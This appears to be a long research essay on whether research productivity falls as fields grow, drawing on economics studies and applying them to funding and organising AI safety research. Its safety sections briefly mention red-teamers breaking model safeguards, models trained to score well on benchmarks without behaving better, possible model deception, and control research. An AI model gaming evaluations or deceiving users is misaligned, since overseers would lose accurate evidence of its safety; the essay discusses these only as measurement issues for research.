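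Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* also argues against the usual interpretation of the decline, that ideas are getting harder to find. But the argument is hard to extend to drug approvals, which measure the results of research much more directly than national productivity does. Of Bloom and colleagues' results, those for the whole economy are the least useful for studying a single field, because so much besides research affects national productivity.

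### Why research productivity might fall

If research productivity has really fallen, the most obvious explanation is that people find the easier ideas first, which economists call "fishing out". It needn't happen, because each discovery can also provide tools for the next one.

The economist Benjamin Jones proposed a related explanation, the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, people must learn more before they can contribute, or else specialise and work in teams. In 2009 he reported that inventors were older at their first invention, and worked in larger teams, as knowledge grew. The delay alone can't explain a very large fall in research productivity, because someone who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses only an eighth of a career. Narrower expertise could reduce it more, if people fail to notice ideas that draw on two specialties.

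*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks in AI papers for signs of a growing burden of knowledge, such as larger teams, more specialised authors and longer reference lists. It finds "decent evidence" that the burden is increasing. These signs can all have other causes, such as easier collaboration online. A rising age at first contribution would be stronger evidence, at least in a field whose newcomers don't come from other careers.

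Duplication can lower research productivity even if plenty of easy ideas remain. Suppose a problem has 100 equally promising approaches and each team picks one at random. Ten teams will try about 9.6 different approaches, while 100 teams will try about 63, only 6.6 times as many. Real teams can read about each other's work, but they rarely publish their failures. Bloom and colleagues mention research by Akcigit and Liu suggesting that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends.

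Finally, an expanding research workforce may draw in people who are less suited to research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the labour force doing research roughly tripled. They inferred ability from earnings. Researchers who left for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people close to choosing other work were weaker researchers than average. Most of the estimated fall comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who became researchers declined, which slightly raised the average.

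Ekerdt and Wu also cite more direct evidence of selection from a study of Denmark, where a 2002 policy change expanded PhD enrolment and the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially. This supports the simplest form of the dilution claim, that growth lowers average ability.

A 49% fall over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. Bloom and colleagues added a similar amount, one percentage point, to the growth of earnings, so the table already roughly allows for selection, and most of the falls in it are still large. Selection matters more for forecasts, because the decline in average ability should end when the share of people in research stops rising, whereas fishing out would continue. When Ekerdt and Wu separated the two effects, their models predicted long-run economic growth 1.85 times as high. Their estimate depends on pay reflecting research ability, which is doubtful where people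 accept low salaries to work on a cause.

Selection can also raise the average ability of a field's researchers as less able people leave. UAlbany's *Mapping Innovation, Output in the Publishing Life Cycle* describes a study which found that the quality of a scientist's research declines with experience, but that scientists who remain active are abler on average than young ones. In a fast-growing field, less able researchers have had little time to leave, so average ability may be low for a while even if new recruits are as able as the founders were.

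These explanations make different predictions about a field that stops growing:

| Explanation | Research productivity if headcount stops rising | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Easier ideas come first | Keeps falling as people solve more problems | Founders and newcomers both slow down on old problems but not on new ones |
| Burden of knowledge | Keeps falling as knowledge accumulates | Later first contributions, narrower expertise and larger teams |
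| Duplication | Stops falling, and recovers if people spread out | Separate groups reaching the same result or dead end at about the same time |
| Selection | Stops falling, and recovers if less suitable people leave | Founders do as well as before, while each new cohort starts at a lower level |

### Machine learning

Tamay Besiroglu (2020) applied the economists' test to machine learning, a much younger field than agriculture or medicine. Besiroglu measured effort by the number of people who published on a topic, and progress by scores on standard tests, including 56 measures for computer vision alone. The number of researchers rose, but progress didn't visibly speed up, so progress per researcher fell. The economist Matt Clancy describes the study in his newsletter, *What's New Under the Sun*.

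According to data from Li and colleagues, 25 times as many people submitted papers to ICLR in 2025 as in 2017. Even if machine learning had advanced twice as fast in 2025 as in 2017, progress per submitting author would have been 8% of its 2017 level. The actual fall in progress per researcher is probably smaller, because ICLR also became more popular relative to other conferences.

Counting authors leaves out computing, which may now be the larger part of the effort. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on salaries and $1 million on computing, and later spends $2 million on salaries and $20 million on computing. If wages haven't changed, its staff has doubled while its total spending has grown elevenfold. If its rate of progress has tripled, research productivity has risen by 50% per person but fallen by 73% per dollar. Anyone judging whether hiring more researchers would help needs both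 figures, because extra people may achieve little without extra computing.

Computing also affects measured progress, because a larger model can score better without any new idea. An analyst can avoid this problem by measuring how much computing it takes to reach a fixed score. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that newer methods needed 44 times less computing to match it. This separates improvement in methods from spending on bigger models, although researchers may have needed many expensive experiments to find those methods.

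Test scores are also harder to interpret as they approach 100%. Suppose a system's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% in one year and to 97.5% in the next, with the same number of researchers. The yearly gain in accuracy has fallen from 5 points to 2.5, but the error rate has halved each year. Research productivity has therefore fallen by half if measured by accuracy gains, or stayed the same if measured by the proportional reduction in errors. An analyst has to choose between these measures before looking at the results, ideally by asking which better reflects what users care about.

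### What would count as progress in AI safety?

McAleese's estimate of full-time technical AI safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025. If research productivity had stayed constant, the field would have made progress twice as fast in 2025 as in 2022. Nobody can check this, because AI safety has no measure of progress comparable to chip density or crop yields. A suitable measure would mean the same thing every year, track the serious harms the field hopes to prevent, and be impossible for researchers to improve without making AI systems safer.

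Benchmarks for known kinds of bad behaviour are the most convenient measure of progress, but they are not enough. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers beat the best human ideas on several of them within hours, so by this measure the field's research productivity would appear to have leapt in 2026. But the agents worked on well-understood failures, and getting a small model to flatter its users less is weak evidence of whether a much more capable one would deceive them. Developers can also train a model to do well on a published benchmark without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Secret tests reduce that problem, but their designers have to replace them as models improve, which makes results hard to compare across years.

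The time skilled attackers need to break a model's safeguards might be a better measure of its resistance to misuse. An evaluator could give attackers the same number of hours each year and record how many succeed. This is harder to game than a fixed list of questions because attackers can change their approach, but this adaptability makes the measure unstable. Attackers learn from past successes and get better tools, so a constant success rate could mean that safeguards have improved as fast as attacks. The measure also provides little information about models that cause harm when nobody is attacking them.

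Counting real incidents would be the most direct measure of progress, as counting deaths is in medicine. But the count also depends on how widely people use AI and how much companies disclose. If research halved the number of harmful actions per task while people gave AI systems four times as many tasks, the total number of harmful actions would double even though the research succeeded. Dividing by the number of tasks would correct for this, if companies published that number. Incident counts still wouldn't measure progress in preventing catastrophes that have never happened, which are the main concern of many people in the field.

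Interpretability researchers might prefer to measure how much of a model's behaviour they can explain. This measure has no clear unit, and an explanation that works for one model may not work for its successor. People could also understand a model well and still be unable to make it safe.

Expert estimates of AI risk cover every kind of harm, but they reflect both the effects of safety research and news about AI's capabilities. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% in both 2022 and 2025, safety research may have achieved nothing, or it may have exactly offset faster progress in AI. Surveys would be more useful if they held the danger constant, for example by asking how likely today's methods are to control a system with specified abilities. The answers would still be opinions, often from people whose funding depends on the field's success.

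Some crop research goes into maintaining existing yields, because pests and diseases adapt. If this work only just keeps up, yields stay the same and the economists' test, which is based on yield growth, gives a research productivity of zero, even though yields would fall if the work stopped. Much of AI safety research may also be maintenance, since new models can fail in new ways.

The best available option is probably to measure the field against both a fixed target and a moving one. For the fixed target, an analyst would keep an old model and record how many hours of work it takes each year to bring it to a given standard of safety, much as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet. If it took 1,000 hours in 2022 and 50 in 2025, researchers have become much better at solving the problems of 2022. For the moving target, independent testers would measure how far the newest models fall short of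 the same standard. If the hours fall while the shortfall grows, safety research is advancing, but more slowly than AI capabilities.

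## Finding out whether size is the cause

Suppose AI safety had a trusted measure of progress, and progress per researcher halved while the field grew fourfold. Growth might be the cause, but over the same years the field would also have aged, acquired new funders and moved to more fashionable topics, and any of these changes could have caused the drop on its own. Statistical adjustment can separate these possible causes only if they vary independently, which they hardly do within one field over a few years.

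A natural experiment avoids this problem. Some outside event, such as a war or the fall of a government, adds people to certain fields or removes them, for reasons that have nothing to do with how those fields were doing. Researchers then compare the affected fields with similar ones that the event missed:

effect = change in affected fields − change in comparison fields

Anything that changed both groups equally cancels out. The result depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

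Newcomers can have two opposite effects on other researchers. They can displace them by taking posts, journal pages or attention that those researchers would otherwise have had. They can also create spillovers, if their ideas make other people more productive.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For most of its history the Soviet Union restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West, and the two communities came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, the ratio of Soviet to American papers was 1.4 in integral equations but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) counts 336 who went to the United States.

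The Soviet émigrés were equal in number to only about 1% of the 29,392 American mathematicians in the study, but they were exceptionally productive and worked in a few areas. Their share of American papers rose to about 12% in the ten most "Soviet" fields and stayed below 4% in the ten most "American" ones.

Borjas and Doran scored each American from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect overlap) on how closely the mix of fields in that person's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix. They then checked whose output changed after 1992. This is a good comparison because hardly anyone choosing a specialty in the 1970s expected Soviet rivals to arrive.

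Moving from 0 to 1 on the overlap score lowered output by 0.133 papers a year, or about 2.2 papers over 17 years. That is a third of the 6.8 papers that the average American published, but it applies only to someone with perfect overlap. None of the ten most prolific Americans scored above 0.63. The average score among American doctoral supervisors was 0.09, which implies a loss of 0.2 papers, or 3%.

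Perfect overlap roughly tripled the yearly chance that a mathematician with less than ten years' experience would stop publishing. The effect on older mathematicians was too small to distinguish from chance. The quarter of Americans with the most overlap wrote about 18% fewer papers that reached the top tenth by citations. Those who coauthored with an émigré had no such decline, although the émigrés may have chosen promising coauthors.

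The most likely reason is that the number of posts barely changed. Mathematics departments that granted doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the number fell at the leading departments. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all of them refused.

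Whether American mathematics as a whole gained depends on how much the newcomers displaced:

displacement rate = papers that incumbents lost / papers that newcomers wrote

A rate of 0 means that the newcomers' papers all added to the total, and a rate of 1 means that the total stayed the same. Borjas and Doran estimated the lost papers in two ways. First, they projected each group's output from its record before 1992. Between 1992 and 1999, the Americans published 607 fewer papers a year than projected, while the émigrés published 371 a year, a rate of 1.6 lost papers for each émigré paper. Second, they fitted a model to the whole period up to 2008 and removed the effect of overlap. This gave a shortfall of 149 papers a year against 433 by émigrés, a rate of 0.34.

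These rates differ greatly, and the second shortfall is small enough to be due to chance. The projection behind the higher rate should also have been accurate for the Americans with the least overlap, but they published 39% more than it predicted. The evidence that some people lost work to the newcomers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Americans as a group produced less. Neither method showed a statistically significant change in the combined total.

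Competition for jobs may not explain all the losses, because Soviet mathematicians who stayed at home could now compete for space in Western journals. Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis for other countries to separate the two effects. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses tended to be larger where more émigrés had settled and where mathematicians published in more international journals. Both kinds of competition probably mattered, but ten countries is a small sample, and the result for journals could easily be chance on one of the three measures of overlap.

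### Refugee chemists and American patents

In April 1933, a new German law forced Jewish civil servants, including university professors, out of their posts. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) identified 93 academic chemists who lost their posts in Germany and later Austria. Twenty-six of them went on to work in the United States.

To measure the émigrés' effect, Moser and colleagues used 166 of the US patent office's classes of inventions. Émigrés held patents in 60 classes, while in the other 106, other German chemists held patents but émigrés did not. Comparing the two groups accounts for the possibility that American patenting would have grown anyway in subjects where German chemists were strong. The counts below include patents by US inventors but exclude the émigrés' own.

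| Classes | Patents per class per year before 1933 | From 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| With patents by other German chemists only | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The difference between the two changes is 107.8 patents per class per year. After adjusting for the age of each class, foreign patenting and agreements between firms to share patents, Moser and colleagues estimate the difference at 75.4, or 31% of the average in the comparison classes.

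The émigrés may have moved into subjects that were about to boom. To account for this, Moser and colleagues predicted where émigrés would work from the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when nobody was choosing a subject with an American career in mind. This raised the estimate to 71%. They suggest that the émigrés instead ended up in less promising subjects, partly because antisemitic employers kept them out of better ones.

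The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, which seems too large for the professors alone to have caused. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes is about 4,500 a year, or more than 170 per émigré professor, though this counts some patents more than once because a patent can belong to several classes. Younger refugee chemists worked in the same areas and probably contributed, and wartime demand may also have favoured these classes. When Moser and colleagues allowed for each class's earlier trend, the estimates for many individual years were no longer statistically significant, although the yearly estimates taken together still were.

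The gain came from inventors new to the émigré classes. The number entering an émigré class each year rose by 58, or 35% of the average in the comparison classes, and about three-quarters of these additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Established inventors did not contribute to the gain, and those with more of their patents in émigré classes became very slightly less likely to patent again.

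Some of the émigrés' influence is visible in individual careers. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents in the 166 classes before 1933 and 568 afterwards, over 80% of them solely in émigré classes. This doesn't prove that the émigrés made these people inventive, since many would have been too young to patent before 1933.

### Losing colleagues, supervisors and collaborators

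The German dismissals can also be used to test how losing colleagues affects the researchers who stay. According to Onozuka (2012), a Japanese summary of one of Fabian Waldinger's studies, between 13% and 18% of researchers lost their posts in 1933 and 1934. Some departments lost more than half their scholars while others at the same university lost none. The law decided who had to leave, so these losses did not depend on how well a department had been doing.

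Waldinger (2012), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed at German universities after the Nazi government dismissed many of their colleagues. He found no evidence that the number or quality of colleagues in their department affected their output. This counts against the view that brilliant colleagues make a researcher more productive. But a department that lost people might also have had more money or equipment for those who remained, which could have hidden the effect of losing their colleagues' ideas.

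Working together seems to matter more than working in the same building. An earlier draft of the study, from 2009, also estimated that losing a coauthor of average quality lowered a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

Doctoral students depended heavily on their professors. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the dismissals in mathematics to estimate the effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average department and one better than five in six. This increased a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10, and added 6.3 lifetime citations. For a growing field, this suggests that a shortage of good supervisors could do more lasting harm than a shortage of good colleagues.

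Departments declined for a long time after the dismissals. According to Moser and colleagues, Waldinger attributes this to weaker hiring, not to the loss of the dismissed scientists' influence on their colleagues.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied how the unexpected death of a leading life scientist affected former coauthors, and found that they became less productive. But the study covers only these close collaborators, so it leaves out other researchers who might have done better without the star.

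In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked for such people. They compared small research areas in which a star scientist had died early with similar areas whose stars were still alive. The dead stars' collaborators published less in the affected areas, but outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader of an area, even if the leader had done nothing to keep them out.

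Researchers in a field can also lose contact with each other without the field shrinking, as happened during the First World War and the postwar boycott of German and Austrian scientists. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that scientists whose subjects had relied on leading work from abroad published less in top journals and introduced fewer new scientific words than those whose subjects had relied on leading work from home. This is the most direct evidence on novelty from any of these events, and it suggests that access to the best ideas matters more than the number of researchers.

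### Why some newcomers help and others displace

The two studies of arrivals reached different conclusions, but neither found that established researchers gained on average. Moser and colleagues found a large total gain in chemistry because they also counted people who took up the subject later. Borjas and Doran's totals include only the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990, so they omit the kind of entrant who produced that gain.

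This omission probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Borjas and Doran found in a separate analysis that doctoral students with an émigré supervisor published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3% of students had an émigré supervisor, and students whose American supervisors worked in Soviet-style fields published less. By Borjas and Doran's rough calculation, average output per student fell slightly. It doesn't show whether the émigrés attracted more students into mathematics.

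Limits on jobs and publication are a better explanation. A patent office can grant every application that meets its rules, and chemical firms could hire people outside universities. A mathematician in 1992, however, competed for a nearly fixed number of professorships and limited journal pages.

It also matters whether newcomers know something different and whether others can use it. Soviet mathematicians brought new knowledge, since the share of American citations to Soviet work roughly tripled. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet work could help with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. But the Americans best placed to use this knowledge were also the émigrés' closest competitors. The refugee chemists more often entered subjects in which American invention had been weak, so they had fewer established rivals.

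| Condition | Added people tend to help if | Added people tend to displace others if |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and money | They grow with the number of researchers | They stay fixed, as in American mathematics |
| Room for results | Outlets can accept all sound work, as with patents | Journals or conferences have few places |
| Knowledge | Newcomers fill a gap, as the refugee chemists did | Newcomers do what incumbents already do |
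| Working relationship | Newcomers become coauthors or good supervisors | Newcomers work separately on the same problems |
| Openness | Outsiders can question the leading ideas | Leaders or their allies deter people with other approaches |
| What the analyst counts | The field's total, including later entrants | Only the output of people already there |

The last row is about measurement, which can reverse the answer by itself. For example, if an incumbent loses a grant to someone who uses it better, the incumbent's output falls while the field's total output rises.

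### Which conditions hold in AI safety

The most important difference between AI safety and American mathematics in the 1990s is that jobs and funding in AI safety have grown, as has the room for papers at the main machine-learning conferences. Newcomers with machine-learning experience may also bring methods that the founders lacked. All of this favours spillovers.

The number of newcomers may now be growing faster than the number of posts. At the growth rate implied by McAleese's staff estimates, the field would add about 440 posts in a year, or fewer than 900 if his count missed half the field. That is well below the 2,000 or more people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026, although some of them will return to university or take jobs that his count leaves out. If there is a shortage, the Soviet case suggests that it will hurt people early in their careers first, and they would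 be missed by a comparison of established researchers' publication lists.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the supply of good mentors, or of computing for researchers outside the large companies, has kept pace with the number of people who need it. The field also has so few grantmakers that a handful of shared opinions among them could unintentionally deter unusual work. Although newcomers can post their work online without anyone's permission, doing so doesn't provide a salary.

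### Experiments a young field could run

Rather than wait for a government to collapse, a young field can learn from decisions that its own institutions already make, provided they keep records.

The simplest source is a fellowship's cut-off. Suppose a programme scores 500 applicants and admits the top 50. The applicant ranked 51st is probably almost as able as the one ranked 50th, so a later difference between people just above and just below the cut-off is probably due to the fellowship. Differences between all fellows and all rejected applicants would mostly reflect the selectors' ability to recognise talent.

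For this to work, the selectors must fix the scores before anyone knows where the cutoff will fall. If they can raise a favourite from 51st to 50th, the two groups are no longer alike. The programme must also follow rejected applicants as carefully as fellows, which means asking for consent on the application form and searching for both groups' later work in the same way. Some rejected applicants will attend another fellowship, so the comparison will show how much this fellowship adds to the available alternatives, which may be what its funder wants to know.

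One round rarely includes enough people to detect an effect. Suppose 50% of people just below the cutoff still work in the field two years later, compared with 65% of those just above it. An analyst would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten people on each side of the cutoff per round, that would take 17 rounds, so several programmes would have to pool their data. Including people further from the cutoff gives a larger sample, but the analyst then has to adjust for real differences in ability.

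Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off also can't detect displacement. Suppose 50 people just above the line and 50 just below it compete for 40 jobs. Without the fellowship, 20 people from each group would get one. With it, 30 fellows and 10 rejected applicants do. The fellowship seems to raise the employment rate from 20% to 60%. The fellows may be better trained, but the field has 40 people either way.

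To find out how growth affects everyone else, funders would have to vary the number of newcomers. A group of programmes could list 20 research topics of similar size and age, draw 10 by lot, and offer twice as many places in those for two years. The outcomes should cover everyone working on each topic:

- the output of people who were there before the draw, by fractional counting
- the topic's total output, including that of newcomers
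- how many early-career researchers leave
- how experts rate the novelty of a sample of papers, without knowing which topics received extra places

Newcomers have added to the field if total output rises while incumbents' output stays level, and have displaced incumbents' work if incumbents' output falls by as much as newcomers contribute. With 20 topics, the experiment would detect only large effects, and it would miss some displacement if people move between topics. It would still test the dilution claim more directly than another decade of growth curves.

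Programmes could learn how much mentoring helps by comparing fellows whose mentor withdrew at short notice because of illness with fellows whose mentors stayed. The reason for leaving matters, because including mentors who quit failing projects would make mentoring look more valuable than it is. Sudden withdrawals due to illness are rare, so programmes need to record the date and reason whenever a mentor leaves, even if it takes several years to collect enough cases to analyse.

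## Choosing how to fund and organise a growing field

Funders have to make this year's grants before the results of any such experiment are available. Those grants influence how large teams are, how widely money is spread, how long it lasts and which topics researchers choose. There is evidence from other fields on each of these choices, though not all of it applies to AI safety.

### Small teams or large ones

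If small teams did more original work, a funder could keep a large field inventive by supporting many of them. Wu, Wang and Evans made the best-known case that small teams do more original work in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), and *Nature* published a later version in 2019. They calculated disruption (CD) scores for more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Solo authors and teams of five were equally likely to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but solo authors were 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained when they compared papers by the same author, so inventive people preferring to work alone isn't the main explanation.

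Two other results from Wu and colleagues should worry a funder of AI safety. First, small teams' tendency to produce more disruptive work did not appear in fields such as computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The data covered only journals, so the missing papers may explain this exception. Second, among papers that acknowledged funding from large government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, or that a funded plan commits a small team to a fixed course. In either case, funding small teams might not produce the originality that unfunded ones seem to have.

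Later studies disagree about whether small teams are more disruptive. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), Petersen and colleagues adjusted for the growth of citations and found that disruption rose with team size, but by only 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and teams of 25. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), Lin, Li and Wu traced this reversal to counting citations for only five years. Papers by small teams take longer to be cited, and small teams scored higher again when citations were counted for ten years or more.

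The analysis can be done in many defensible ways, so Leibel and Bornmann (2025) ran 320 versions of it in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*. Small teams scored significantly higher in 222 versions and large teams in 38. Leibel and Bornmann then kept the 60 versions they considered most plausible, all of which compared papers by the same author, adjusted for citation counts and allowed at least ten years for citations. Small teams scored significantly higher in 58 of these, and large teams in none.

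But on average, a paper with seven authors scored only about 0.05 standard deviations lower than one with two. The gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile was 0.30 standard deviations, so whom a funder supports matters about six times as much as whether they work in a team of two or seven.

In October 2026, Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argued that even the direction of the effect is wrong. Larger teams cite more sources, which tends to lower their CD scores. Huang and Xie deleted references at random from papers with several authors until their reference lists were as short as those of solo papers. After that, larger teams scored higher. They also proposed a new index, which applies the CD formula to one source at a time and averages the results:

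1D = average over all sources r of (F_r − B_r) / (F_r + B_r + R_r)

Here F_r, B_r and R_r are the CD index's three groups of later papers, counted as if r were the scored paper's only source. The average score rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. Huang and Xie tested the index on six lists of prizewinning or otherwise celebrated papers. Given a random celebrated paper and a random ordinary one, the new index scores the celebrated paper higher 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the list, compared with 26% to 79% for the CD index.

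Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, that almost every important paper counts as disruptive on the new index. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its sources has 50. At most 50 later papers can cite both, so the paper's score against that source is at least (1,000 − 2 × 50) / 1,000, or 0.9. Most papers have many little-cited sources, so a famous paper will score highly even if nearly everyone cites it together with its main predecessor. One Nobel-winning paper from 1995 reported producing a new state of matter in sodium, soon after another group had done so in rubidium. The sodium paper scores −0.55 on the CD index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative CD scores, 106 have positive scores on the new index.

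This objection also weakens the test on celebrated papers. Such papers have many citations, so an index that rises with citations will score them highly whether or not they displaced earlier work. Larger teams also receive more citations on average. Comparing papers that have equal numbers of citations but different team sizes would show how much of the new result depends on citation counts.

In their reply, Lin and colleagues found that among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, those with several authors were more likely to fall in the lowest 5% of CD scores. This supports the claim that large teams build on earlier work more often, but it doesn't show that small teams write more of the highly disruptive papers.

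AI safety funders therefore have little reason to prefer any team size for its own sake. One person with a good adviser may be enough for a theoretical question, while testing a company's newest model for dangerous abilities may take engineers, secure computing and experts on the relevant danger.

### A few large grants or many small ones

Whether to spread money widely depends on how quickly the returns to a larger grant diminish. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, examined 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They fitted the equation

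impact = a × funding^b

where a and b are constants. If b is above 1, one large grant achieves more than two half its size. If b is below 1, the two smaller grants achieve more. For the number of papers, b was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.84 in chemistry and 0.39 in ecology and evolution. With b at 0.40, a researcher with twice the money publishes 32% more papers, whereas a second researcher with an ordinary grant adds 100%.

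In these data, large grants did not lead to the rare, important discoveries that might have justified them. The most cited article by a researcher with a double grant had on average 14% fewer citations than the most cited article from two researchers who each had half as much. Together, the two researchers also produced 20% more highly cited articles. On average, researchers whose grants increased did not publish more afterwards.

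The comparison assumes that the funder can find a second researcher as good as the first. In a young field, that person may be a newcomer who needs supervision. The Canadian grants covered students, supplies and fieldwork, while independent AI safety researchers often live on their grants. Halving such a grant may end the research because the researcher has to take another job. A funder could spread money across more people only if each still received a full salary.

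*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) comes closer to measuring novelty. It identifies keywords whose use in medical and biological papers was growing unusually fast, and counts how often grant holders used them. Researchers with larger grants generally used more of these keywords, but the smallest grants, under 5 million yen a year, yielded the most keywords per yen.

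That result exaggerates the advantage of small grants, because Ohniwa and colleagues divided everything a researcher published in the next six years by the size of the grant. For example, if a researcher would have used 18 new keywords without a grant, 20 with 2 million yen and 30 with 20 million, the small grant seems to yield 10 keywords per million yen and the large one 1.5. But the grants added only 2 and 12 keywords, or 1 and 0.6 per million yen, so the small grant's advantage shrinks from almost sevenfold to less than twofold. Counting fast-growing keywords also rewards people who join a new trend early, not just those who start it.

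*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019), a wider review, supports the same conclusion. It examined 92 publications, of which 24 had data on grant size and research performance. Most of those 24 found that returns levelled off or diminished above a certain grant size, which varied between fields and countries. Among 12,720 researchers in Quebec, for example, additional funding generally produced progressively smaller gains in papers and citations. Most of the 92 publications also argued for spreading funding more widely, but that is weaker evidence because 28 of the 92 were opinion pieces, editorials or blog posts. Nearly half of the publications dealt with medicine, and none of the evidence comes from a field much like AI safety.

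Some researchers think funders should concentrate money more than they do. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* describes Hicks and Katz's argument that researchers differ far more in performance than in funding, and that no public official would dare to make funding equally unequal. However, some of the inequality in performance may result from earlier inequality in funding. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out that science often advances through expensive shared resources such as telescopes, supercomputers and large databases.

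In AI safety, computing is the clearest example of a resource that becomes less useful when it is split up. If ten groups each get a tenth of a computing cluster, none of them can train a model that needs the whole cluster. But a funder can decide on salaries and equipment separately, supporting many people and buying one cluster for them to share.

### Longer and freer funding

A grant's conditions may matter as much as its size. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared biomedical researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists on standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI, an American non-profit, supports people for five years at a time, often renews that support and encourages them to take risks. The NIH grants had shorter review cycles, set deliverables in advance and tolerated less failure.

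HHMI chooses outstanding people, so a simple comparison with NIH-funded scientists would mostly reflect who was better to begin with. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists whose earlier careers resembled those of HHMI investigators, and compared how each group's work changed over time. The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into new lines of research.

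Azoulay's HHMI study is the best evidence here for giving researchers more time and freedom, but it doesn't isolate which part of an HHMI appointment helped. The appointment also brings prestige and money, and HHMI's selectors may have noticed promise that a publication record doesn't reveal. According to the blog Nintil, the reported effect may be too large to be true, and Azoulay himself is unsure how well the model would scale beyond a narrow elite. A funder expanding a field will mostly be choosing among people with short records, and long commitments to them are riskier.

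AI safety researchers work under very different conditions:

| Setting | Time researchers can usually count on | Who chooses the question | A step towards the HHMI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fellowships | A few months | The fellow and mentor | Grants of two or three years for some former fellows |
| Company teams | Years, if priorities don't change | Mostly the company | Protected time for work with no use in a product |
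| Universities | A career for professors, one grant or contract for junior staff | The researcher, within what funders support | Grants to people instead of projects |
| Independent grantees | Often a year or less | The researcher, with a funder's approval | Renewal decisions well before the money runs out |
| Government institutes | Years, subject to budgets | Largely officials and ministers | Posts for research that no current policy requires |

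Longer funding seems most valuable for fellows. A fellow with three months of funding needs a project that is almost certain to produce a result in time, so they will tend to choose the kind of well-specified question that Chen and colleagues' AI agents already handled well. If people's advantage over AI now lies in open-ended research, funders should worry about programmes that leave no time for it.

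A funder could treat the short fellowship as a trial and then support a few of the fellows for several years. The cut-off for those longer grants would allow the same kind of test as the cut-off for a fellowship.

### Paying researchers to change topic

Funders often announce money for a neglected problem to get more people working on it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) studied how scientists respond to targeted funding opportunities at the NIH. He found that it takes a lot of money to persuade a scientist to move even slightly away from their existing work. But the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

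Some grant applicants would have worked on the topic anyway. If a funder makes ten grants of $100,000 and eight of the recipients were already planning similar work, it has redirected two people at a cost of $500,000 each, though the other eight may do more or better research with the money. Funders can estimate the share of applicants who would have worked on the topic without a grant by asking unsuccessful applicants a year later what they worked on.

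Countries have redirected research by spending enough money on it. Servedio, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-free growth in regional scientific capacity building explains long-term scientific dominance*, used the addresses on papers to track researchers entering regions around the world. California had led semiconductor research for decades, and China entered the field only in the early 1980s. By 2007, more semiconductor researchers in total had moved to China or started publishing there than had done so in California. Servedio and colleagues credit this partly to a national plan for science and technology, although they didn't compare the outcome with what would have happened without it.

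AI safety seems to need less of this persuasion at present, since machine-learning researchers are moving into it in large numbers, though unevenly across topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the public tracker of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 657 are mainly about interpretability. Only nine are mainly about control, which means keeping AI systems from causing harm even if the systems try to. Five are mainly about "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. The tracker gives each paper a single topic and omits preprints and forum posts, so it probably understates the work on control and model organisms.

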